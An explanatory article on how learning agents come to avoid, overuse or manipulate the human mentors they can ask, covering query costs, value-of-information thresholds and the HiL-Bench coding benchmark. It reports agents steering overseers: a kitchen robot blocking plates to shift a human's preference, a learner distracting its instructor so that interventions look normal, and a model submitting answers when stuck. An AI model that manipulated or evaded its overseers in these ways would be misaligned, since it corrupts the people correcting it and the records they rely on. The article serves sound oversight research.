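# How AI agents learn to avoid, overuse or manipulate the humans they can ask for help

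## Agents that can ask a human, and what can go wrong

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and adjusts its later choices according to how earlier ones turned out. The term covers robots, driving software, game-playing programs and the language-model agents that write code or handle customer requests. Many of these agents have a mentor, a person or a program standing in for one, whom the agent can ask what to do or who can override it. The mentor's time is limited, so designers often cap its use or subtract from the agent's score when the agent uses it. Training then optimizes this penalty along with the rest of the score. An agent can learn to stop asking, to rely on the mentor more than it needs to, or to behave in ways that change when the mentor steps in and what the mentor says.

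Designers let agents ask humans for help despite these problems because pure trial and error goes badly wherever some mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore enough to eventually perform optimally in any computable environment. They proved that, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent will sooner or later be destroyed or become so limited that it can't even get itself destroyed. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything to rule out every possibility. Letting a mentor do the exploring avoids this. The mentor need not be an expert, as long as the designer can trust them not to cause the disaster in question.

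### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions. For each state, a policy may name one action or give each action a probability.

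Training looks past the next reward to the return, which is the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Goal" here is shorthand for what the training procedure selects for. Training strengthens choices that bring a higher return and weakens the rest.

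In the textbook chapter's example, a robot collects empty cans in an office, sometimes with help from people. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot. It then gets a penalty of 3 for needing rescue, and its battery goes back to high.

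The best policy depends heavily on the penalty of 3 for a rescue. Suppose that a search brings in one can on average, waiting brings in almost none, one search in ten takes the battery from high to low, one in ten on a low battery runs it flat, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy then drives home on a low battery as long as the penalty is more than about 1.6. Below that figure, it keeps searching until the battery dies. If there is no penalty, driving home is never the better choice, whatever the probabilities, because a rescue ends in the same full battery and the robot may pick up a few cans first. The robot then uses the office staff as a charging service, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

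### Queries and interventions

An agent can request help by sending a query, or a mentor can intervene by stopping the agent, blocking it or taking over. In their review of safe exploration, Cohen and colleagues separate methods in which the agent asks for help from methods in which a teacher steps in at will. An agent that is confidently wrong won't send a query, and a mentor will intervene only if they are watching closely enough and react in time.

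Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask users for input and how often users interrupted it in late 2025 and early 2026. As tasks got harder, the agent stopped to ask more often, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Newcomers interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%, although experienced users were also about twice as likely to let the agent run without approving each action. They had moved from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in. Claude itself sorted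 the reasons into categories, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions.

Counts like these are hard to interpret alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the agent probably did improve. If we didn't know the success rate, the same fall could mean that the agent had only become better at not getting stopped.

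A question interrupts the mentor as well as taking time to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one mentor who looks after several agents, and they count the interruption separately from the work of answering. If an agent finds the answer in old records and withdraws its question, the interruption has still happened. The mentor in the model answers at most one question per period, so a question that an agent could have settled alone may delay another that only the mentor can settle. Wang and colleagues show that, as a result, no ranking computed one agent at a time gives the best order for answering, because that order depends on everything else in the queue.

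Some questions are also worse than others. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score each question by how much of the user's attention it takes. Every question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. In one of their examples, an agent needlessly asks a customer to confirm the only order the customer has. In another, an agent proposes a replacement item, which only the customer can approve. Simply counting questions would treat these two alike. When annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the scores about which took more effort in 75% of the judgements that were not ties.

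Zhang and colleagues then imposed a query budget of one to three questions per task. Across eight language models doing customer-service work, the budget cut the attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward that the models earned with unlimited questions. So agents could drop many of their questions with little loss of reward, but not all of them.

Interventions demand sustained attention, which people are bad at. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gathers the evidence. Users who approve one prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Users who mostly watch lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is currently doing, and over time they lose the skills they would need to take over. Bainbridge named this the irony of automation in 1983, because the more the machine does,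 the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when one is needed. A mentor who rarely has to act must still keep watching, and may get worse at the job over time. This is a position paper, and some of its newer evidence on AI consists of self-reports and early studies, but the findings on older kinds of automation rest on decades of work.

### The mentor as part of the environment

Standard reinforcement learning has no separate category for people. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which includes a robot's own motors and also the mentor. The training procedure therefore treats an instructor's foot on the brake the same way as a patch of ice. Both are events that follow certain actions with certain probabilities and raise or lower the return. If an action makes the mentor more likely to respond in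 a way that raises the return, or less likely to respond in a way that lowers it, training reinforces that action, whether or not the designer intended it.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an extreme case. Because humans are part of the agent's environment, an agent scored on how highly people value their interactions with the world may raise its score by altering the people. Hibbard illustrates this with an agent that performs brain surgery on a human and then receives rewards whether or not it helps.

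What drives such behaviour is usually called an "incentive". *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes incentives as secondary objectives that a goal and an environment produce together. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives everyday examples, such as the incentive chess players often have to capture the opponent's queen. A chess program often has the same incentive, even if it isn't rewarded for capturing queens, because capturing one tends to help it win. Reasoning about incentives predicts behaviour, imperfectly, without any knowledge of how the agent works inside. It assumes only that the agent is competent enough to find what raises its score.

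Carey and colleagues also supply a test for a single decision. Draw the problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to control some quantity $X$ only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to $X$ and on to its score:

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow X \rightarrow \text{score}$$

Now let $X$ be the mentor's behaviour. The agent's actions affect $X$, since a mentor who took no notice of the agent would be useless. $X$ in turn affects the score, either directly, because the designer subtracts an intervention penalty each time the mentor steps in, or through what happens next. Almost any system with a useful mentor therefore has the full chain, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the mentor. Whether it does, and in which direction, depends on the numbers, as it did for the robot and its rescuers.

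An agent can manipulate people without intending to deceive them or having any notion of what a person is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a robot that shares a simulated kitchen with a human who cares only about delivering plates. The pair can deliver three onions in the time it takes to deliver one plate, so the robot would earn more reward if the human came to prefer onions. Without saying anything false, the robot can cause this change by blocking the plates until the human gives up and starts delivering onions. It only has to repeat an action that has earned reward before.

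### Three faults in a driving lesson

A learner driver can ask the instructor a question at any moment, and the instructor can use a second brake pedal at any moment. Suppose the learner responds only to points, gaining some for each mile and losing some for each question and each time the instructor brakes. Each rule is reasonable, since the first rewards progress, the second spares the instructor's attention and the third discourages driving that needs correction.

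The learner may come to ask too little. For example, a learner driving a car might stop asking after fifty ordinary junctions where each question lost it points and the answers changed nothing. When the car then reaches a level crossing whose warning lights are out, the learner doesn't ask, because the penalty has discouraged questions everywhere, even where the designer would have waived it.

Suppose the driving school doesn't deduct points when the learner asks a question or the instructor brakes. The learner may then rely on the instructor too much, because the instructor is better at judging gaps in traffic. The learner asks at every turn, or rolls forward and leaves the instructor to brake. They cover the miles, but the instructor goes home exhausted. If the learner also earns points for the miles the instructor drives after taking over, the learner can even gain points by provoking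 a takeover.

Influencing the instructor is harder to spot, because the number of questions and interventions may look normal. Suppose the learner again loses points whenever the instructor brakes. If the learner happens to chat during a lesson and the instructor brakes less, the learner scores higher and starts to chat more. The learner can also pick up leading questions this way, because "It's clear on the left, isn't it?" gets a yes more often than "Is it clear on the left?", and a yes lets the car move. Chatting changes when the instructor acts and leading questions change what the instructor says, but neither makes the driving safer. The learner doesn't need to plan any of this, only to repeat a habit that happened to earn points. The lesson record also becomes misleading, because a learner who distracts the instructor can have as few interventions as a good driver.

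A human learner would mostly resist these habits, out of fear of a crash and an understanding of what instructors are for. An agent has neither unless someone builds them in, and attempts to do so take two approaches. One changes the reward, and so changes how much a question, a stop or a takeover is worth to the agent. The other changes how the agent models the mentor, so that it no longer treats the mentor's responses as just another part of the world to steer. In the diagram, the first approach roughly corresponds to changing the arrow from the mentor to the score, and the second to changing how the agent accounts for the arrow from its own decision to the mentor.

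Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive on one quantity achieves little if another quantity acts as a proxy for it. This applies to both families. A learner who no longer loses points when the instructor brakes, but still loses points for every minute the car stands still, has nearly the same reason as before to keep the instructor talking.

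## Paying for each answer, and the disaster the agent has never seen

A query cost discourages needless questions, but an agent needs some idea of what an answer is worth to decide when to ask. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a very simple form of this problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward, with a fixed query cost $c$ for each look. The reward counts towards the agent's total either way, but the agent learns from it only if it looks.

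*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but it is hard to say when.

### When another answer is worth its price

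The simplest version of the problem is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose average payouts the agent doesn't know. The agent has $n$ pulls. Let $\mu^*$ be the average payout of the best arm and $R_t$ the reward on pull $t$, and let $Q_t$ be 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 if it doesn't. The agent should minimize its expected regret, which is how far it falls short of someone who knew the best arm all along and never needed to look:

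$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t)\right]$$

The ideal agent pays $c$ for an answer whenever the value of the information exceeds $c$. This rule is very hard to apply because the value of an answer depends on everything the agent might do with it later. Even if each pull can only win or lose, an exact calculation has to cover on the order of $n^{2K}$ possible states of knowledge for $K$ arms and $n$ pulls. For six arms and 10,000 pulls, that is about $10^{48}$ states.

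It helps that the best strategy in the bandit is to look for a while and then stop for good. If looking isn't worthwhile now, it will be worth even less on the next pull, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have one fewer pull in which to use an answer.

A greedy estimate, a shortcut that counts only the value of the next answer, can make an agent stop asking too early. Suppose one arm has won 30 times in 50 observed pulls and another 25 times in 50. No single result can reverse that order, so the agent will favour the same arm whatever it sees next, and the next answer alone has no value. Twenty more answers together might be worth a lot, but a greedy agent won't ask for the first one, and may spend the rest of its pulls on the worse arm.

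Krueger and colleagues propose a "mind-changing cost heuristic" that avoids this. It estimates $\hat{m}$, the number of queries in a row that would bring the second-best arm level with the favourite, and compares the price of all of them with the regret the agent should expect if it committed to the favourite now. The agent keeps paying as long as

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha \cdot \text{expected regret from committing now}$$

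where $\alpha$ is a setting that the designer chooses. Say that $\alpha$ is 1, that changing the agent's mind would take 20 queries, and that committing now would lose an expected 0.01 on each of 10,000 pulls, or 100 in all. At $c=2$ the queries cost 40 and the agent goes on looking. At $c=50$ they cost 1,000 and it stops.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic at both of these prices over 10,000 pulls. It never quite beat the three other methods, but it was more reliable across the two prices. Two of the other methods ignored the price and sometimes did badly as a result. On a six-armed bandit at $c=2$, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than a method that stopped querying at a preset time, and its results depended less on the designer's settings. These experiments were small and preliminary.

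Many standard learning methods fail here completely. Schulze and Evans point out that taking an action and querying always returns exactly $c$ less than taking the same action without querying. A method that learns the value of each option separately will therefore learn never to query. Planning ahead doesn't automatically solve this. They tried a planner that simulates possible futures, in which a query helps only if the simulated agent then uses the answer well. The simulated agents mostly didn't, so the planner rarely queried and got little real experience to improve the simulations with.

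This planner almost never looked at the reward on a bandit with two arms that won 20% and 80% of the time, with $c=0.5$ and 30 pulls, although the best plan was to look on the first few pulls. Schulze and Evans then built a version whose simulated agents learn during each simulation. It came close to the best possible score on runs of more than 15 pulls, but it didn't scale well. On a problem with ten states and 50 episodes, it scored 32.9 out of a possible 50, while a crude rule of looking at each action's reward the first $N$ times scored 42.9. They caution that the rule benefited from rewards that didn't vary much. An action whose reward is usually harmless but occasionally terrible would need many more looks.

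### A mentor who prevents the loss

In active reinforcement learning and several later versions of the problem, an answer tells the agent about a reward it receives whether or not it asks. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner's loss on each round includes $c$ for every outcome it chooses to observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes active reinforcement learning as the case where paying always reveals the reward, and extends it to cases where the reward may stay hidden. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can switch on a monitor, at a cost, to see its rewards. Once the agent knows the way to the goal, the best policy is to walk there with the monitor off and collect a reward it doesn't see.

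A driving instructor at a level crossing does more than report a reward, because the instructor's answer can keep the car off the track. Let $p$ be the probability that acting alone leads to a loss, and let $L$ be the size of that loss. Suppose that the mentor's answer always prevents it and changes nothing else. Acting alone then costs $pL$ on average and asking costs $c$, so the agent should ask when

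$$pL > c$$

If the mentor prevents only a fraction $q$ of the losses, the condition becomes $qpL > c$. Under the bandit rule the agent eventually stops asking, but under this one it should still ask on the thousandth visit if the danger is still there.

A similar threshold applies to a language model that can decline to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a model that scores 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. It should answer only if its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90% if it loses 9, so no fixed level of confidence is right for both penalties.

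Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built language-model agents that consider the stakes when deciding whether to ask the user a question. The agent estimates how likely each possible answer to its task is, simulates the user's replies to several candidate questions, and asks the best one if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. In one comparison, the agent lost 0.05 points per question and earned 1 point for a correct guess in an animal game or 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. It guessed the animal correctly at 55% confidence. With the patient, it kept asking questions after reaching 90% confidence, when an agent with a fixed 90% threshold would have stopped with the wrong diagnosis.

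Dong and colleagues supplied these agents with the stakes, but an agent that learns the stakes from experience may get them badly wrong. Suppose the query cost is 0.5 in both a routine situation and a dangerous one.

| | Routine | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss, $p$ | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Size of the loss, $L$ | 5 | 1,000 |
| Average loss when acting alone, $pL$ | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Right choice at $c=0.5$ | Ask | Ask |
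| Most likely record after 500 unaided tries | About 150 losses | No losses (61% chance) |
| Average loss if training caps penalties at 10 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

Asking is right in both situations. Suppose the agent learns by trying each one unaided 500 times and averaging the results. In the routine situation, it sees about 150 failures, estimates the average loss at roughly 1.5 points and keeps asking. In the dangerous one, it has a $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, chance of seeing no disaster. If it sees none, it estimates the loss at zero, which is less than the 0.5-point penalty for a question, so it stops asking. By its own record, it has saved 250 points by acting alone. But 500 unaided tries lose 500 points on average, twice the total penalty for asking every time.

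More practice helps only slowly. The agent needs about 3,000 unaided tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and that many tries produce three on average. The agent can also forget a disaster it has seen, because many learning rules move an estimate part of the way towards each new result. If the rule moves it a tenth of the way, a single disaster raises the estimated loss from 0 to 100, but about 50 uneventful tries bring it back below 0.5, and the agent again stops asking for help.

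Designers sometimes cap penalties during training, because a single very large penalty can overwhelm everything else the agent has learned. A cap of 10 doesn't affect the routine situation, but in the dangerous one it cuts the average loss to $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$, a fiftieth of the query cost. Even a perfect learner with unlimited experience now stops asking, because not asking earns the higher score. The cap would have to be above 500 for asking to score higher.

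### Why the agent stops asking

An agent can fail to ask for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. When losses are merely rare, the agent lacks evidence, but it can partly make up for this if it already knows how large the loss would be. Suppose it knows that the loss $L$ is 1,000 and starts out treating every value of the disaster's probability $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ tries without a disaster, it estimates $p$ at $1/(n+2)$. After 500 such tries, the expected loss is about 2, so the agent keeps asking until it has had about 2,000 tries without a disaster.

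Agents that simulate outcomes instead of experiencing them can also miss rare cases. In some of their experiments, Krueger and colleagues had agents estimate the value of information by sampling one simulated environment at a time. These agents asked too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful, because knowing a reward made no difference in many of the sampled environments, even when the reward was worth asking about. Sampling more environments would have encouraged earlier questions.

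More training does not fix a score that caps losses or leaves them out. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a plant-watering robot that could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but all the cacti were in the right half, so it never saw the loss. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants in that half, even though they looked different in its input. Outside a simulation, losses can go unrecorded because they are discovered after training ends or because they affect someone else.

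In another version, the robot could ask to be monitored for a penalty of 0.2 per step. How often it asked depended on how training handled the rewards it hadn't seen. When training filled them in with learned predictions, the robot soon stopped asking, which was the best policy in that room. When training counted them as zero, the robot asked all the time, and when training discarded those steps, it asked only when watering plants. The way training handles unseen rewards can therefore make an agent overuse its monitor as well as avoid it.

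An overconfident agent may have plenty of evidence but still put $p$ too low. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much. Such errors carry over into the value of information, so a model that gives an illness zero probability assigns no value to a question that would reveal it. The agents could also ask too much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the combined animal and medical task, the method beat the best tuned alternative by 1.36 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, but at 0.20 it scored 0.96 points less than an agent that never asked.

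The mentor's help also hides the danger. When the agent asks and the mentor prevents the loss, the agent sees only the query cost, so it can't tell a question that averted a disaster from one that was unnecessary. Without an explanation, it can discover the danger only by acting alone, and it may not survive if the disaster is permanent. A mentor can reduce this problem by explaining what would have happened instead of just giving an instruction such as "turn left", provided that training uses the explanation to correct the estimated loss.

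### How question rates change with the price

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) varied the penalty for asking a question. A simulated teacher asked a chatbot "student" about films, and the student could ask one question back before answering. It scored 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and lost between 0 and 2 points if it had asked a question. A question that raises the student's chance of being right from $a$ to $b$ therefore adds $2(b-a)$ to its expected score before the penalty, so with a penalty of 2, asking can never improve the expected score.

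Li and colleagues compared "good" students, who understood the teacher and had all the relevant facts, with "poor" students, who faced misspelled words or missing facts. "Medium" students were in each position half the time. The poor students always asked when the penalty for asking was small, and asked less as it grew. Good students stopped asking at a smaller penalty than the others, and didn't need to ask in tasks where misspelling was the only difficulty. As students asked fewer questions, the accuracy of the poor and medium students fell, while that of the good students held up better.

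The students mostly behaved as $pL > c$ recommends. Those who were more likely to be wrong kept asking at higher query costs. But mistakes were common and all carried the same penalty, so a student could quickly learn what a question was worth. In related tests without a query cost, where the answer was missing from the student's facts, accuracy was below 1% without a question and 88.5% with one, which makes a question worth about 1.75 points by the formula. The study supports using a query cost where failures are frequent and similar in size. It doesn't show how a student would behave when facing a rare mistake with a penalty of 1,000.

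Li and colleagues also give an early example of chatbots relying too much on the teacher. They trained some chatbots on conversations in which the student always asked a question first, then tested them without letting them ask any. These chatbots answered 64.0% of misspelled questions correctly, compared with 75.4% for chatbots that hadn't asked questions in training.

### Cheaper questions, budgets and worst-case training

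One remedy is to lower the query cost before actions that can't be undone. Krueger and colleagues suggest a query cost that varies with the situation and that a human might set as the agent works. They meant it to reflect the expense of keeping a person on call, but the same method could lower the query cost before a payment or a deletion. Designers can often tell that an action is irreversible without knowing how likely it is to go wrong.

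Lowering $c$, the amount deducted for each question, helps only if the agent expects some loss from not asking. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05 does nothing for an agent that has never seen a disaster, because that agent expects no loss in the dangerous situation. If training caps the disaster penalty at 10, $c$ has to fall below 0.01 to make asking worthwhile. Setting $c$ to zero leaves the inexperienced agent indifferent, and rewarding it for asking gives it a reason to get into dangerous situations to collect the reward. Rewards for asking can still be useful. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which trains coding agents to ask for help, scores each question and adds a gate against policies that never ask.

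A query budget lets an agent ask its first few questions without an extra penalty. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a robot in simulated homes to fetch objects from vague instructions, such as "bring the cup" when there were several cups. The robot earned points for succeeding, for completing steps along the way and for asking useful questions. It lost a few points at every step, and lost more for each question beyond the budget. They set the budget at the minimum number of questions the task required, or at one, two or four more than that. Success rates rose with the budget, though the robot also asked more questions than it needed.

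The robot didn't learn to ask from the budget alone. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only success, with a small penalty for each step, it asked no questions and never succeeded. With rewards for intermediate progress, it succeeded 34.9% of the time in unfamiliar homes, and with the full reward, which included points for useful questions, it succeeded 89.8% of the time. A language model with access to the home's layout and the object's identity decided which questions were useful. A designer who needs to protect an agent from an unforeseen disaster doesn't have a list of correct questions to reward.

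A tight budget also forces the agent to choose which questions to ask. In the worked example, a routine question saves 1.5 points on average and a dangerous one saves 1.0, so even a perfectly informed agent would use a limited budget on the routine situation first. An agent that has never seen the disaster would put no value on the dangerous question. The customer-service agents kept most of their reward on average under a budget, but a modest number of tasks may not include a one-in-a-thousand loss. If designers enforce the budget through a penalty that changes during training, they are again penalizing the agent for asking.

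Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, changed how the agent handles uncertainty and kept the reward for asking the same. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, each from a different random start. Such networks tend to agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The method draws $N$ networks, finds the $k$ networks under which the agent's current policy would do worst, improves the policy against those $k$, and repeats. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, the agent prepares for the worst of 20 plausible models, while with $k=N$ it prepares for their average.

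In the main test, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose one of ten labels, earning 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which stood for asking for help, always earned 0.25. The agent should therefore ask when its chance of being right is below 25%. After training on digits, it faced pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had never received a reward.

An agent that relied on a single model asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The worst-of-20 agent asked for help with 29% of them when the method handled all the pictures together, and with 89% when it handled each one separately. For letters, the figures were 6% and 68%. When the agent handling pictures separately didn't ask about a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, as "o" and "s" do. The agent asked for help with at most 2% of new digit pictures, so the extra caution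 caused few needless questions in this test.

The gap between 29% and 89% matters for rare dangers. When the method handles thousands of pictures together, it picks the models that are worst on average, and a model that predicts trouble with just one picture is unlikely to be among them. The method protects best when it concentrates on a single situation.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also made help available only some of the time and penalized the agent for asking when it wasn't. The cautious agents learned to ask only when help was available. But the worst-of-20 agent working on single pictures also asked for help with about 10% of ordinary digits and labelled 84% correctly, compared with 99% for an agent that prepared for the average. In another test, they trained the models on only 1% of the digits. The models hadn't learned that asking for help reliably earns a small reward, so preparing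 for the worst no longer made the agent cautious.

An agent can also act cautiously when it has no way to ask for help. In a simple driving simulation, the agent met obstacles only in the ditch during training, and then met them on the road. Agents that prepared for the average case almost always drove at full speed, while more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Caution worked because some of the models had generalized the penalty for hitting things in the ditch to things on the road. Mohammedalamen and Bowling later applied the method to the plant-watering robot, which then cut its watering of one unfamiliar kind of plant to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants slightly more.

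The method therefore helps most when danger looks unfamiliar. In the worked example, the dangerous situation looks familiar because the agent has been there 500 times. Models trained on 500 visits without a disaster will probably all predict no loss, including the most pessimistic one. The method would do better if the agent knew the size of the loss and drew 20 plausible values of $p$ instead. After 500 clean tries, the highest of the 20 would typically be about 0.007, for an expected loss of 7, and the agent would keep asking for help until it had made roughly 7,000 clean tries instead of 2,000. In formal proposals, pessimistic agents with a mentor also prepare for the worst plausible case. But pessimism about $p$ can't make up for a capped score. With the penalty capped at 10, the same worst case gives an expected loss of only 0.07, and the agent stops asking.

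## Coding agents with a tool for asking a human

A coding agent can finish a task without noticing that it guessed part of the request. If nobody has said how long a program should wait before giving up, the agent can pick a number and hand in code that runs. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't catch this because their instructions are complete. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, released HiL-Bench in April 2026 to find out whether agents ask when something is missing. A question uses one of the agent's limited number of steps but doesn't count against its solution, so any reluctance to ask must come from something other than a penalty.

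### 300 tasks with something missing

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues started from tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Half of the 300 tasks ask for changes to real software projects, and half ask for a database query in SQL. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that lists schools in southern California.

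Each gap has one right answer, which the agent can't look up or easily guess. Trinh and colleagues rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries. Most gaps also become apparent only after the agent has started work. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had the task description and could ask questions but couldn't explore the database, compared with 61% when it had full access.

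The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles them instead of a human. The model compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A vague question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps fills only one. In a check against human annotators, the tool accepted 91% of the questions that the annotators considered relevant, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant.

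Trinh and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. In the first, the agent had all the necessary information from the start. In the second, some of that information was missing and the agent had nobody to ask. In the third, the same information was missing, but the agent could use the tool whenever it chose. An agent succeeded if at least one of three attempts passed. The benchmark includes only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time in the second condition, so guessing almost never works.

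### Measuring how well an agent asks

Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent fills by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. An agent can raise its recall by asking about everything, or protect its precision by asking only one safe question. Ask-F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

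Suppose that a task has five gaps and the agent fills four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = 0.145$$

The ordinary average of 8% and 80% is 44%, but the Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The table gives the launch results of Trinh and colleagues, all in per cent.

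| Model | Success with full information | Success when it must decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86 | 5 | 14 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 36 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 | 57 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67 | 2 | 24 | 57 | 33 |
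| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 36 | 48 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 30 |

Every model did far worse when it had to decide for itself whether to ask. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant.

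Success fell partly because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would fill all four in only about 14% of attempts. Recall is therefore a fairer measure of how well the models asked, but it was still low. No model found more than 36% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that guessing looks safe in these tasks because models know so many common practices.

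Agents that miss a gap need different training from agents that notice it and carry on. The GPT models mostly missed the gaps and built on false assumptions. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the company's summary of the work, highlights a different fault in Claude Opus 4.6. When it had nobody to ask, the model recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of 20 SQL failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With the tool, the figure was 40% of another 20, so having someone to ask made little difference, but both samples are very small.

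### Newer models and stronger instructions

The launch scores are now out of date. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These appear to be success rates with the tool available, since they correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so leaderboard scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's. Even on the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. Progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, below both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

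An agent can almost never pass a task without filling every gap, so the leading models must now be finding most of the gaps. Their success rates don't show how many irrelevant questions they asked. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on them or on similar ones.

An agent's instructions also affect whether it asks questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents in May 2026, each with its own harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and standing instructions. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 3%. Both had a built-in way to ask the user but rarely used it, and some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

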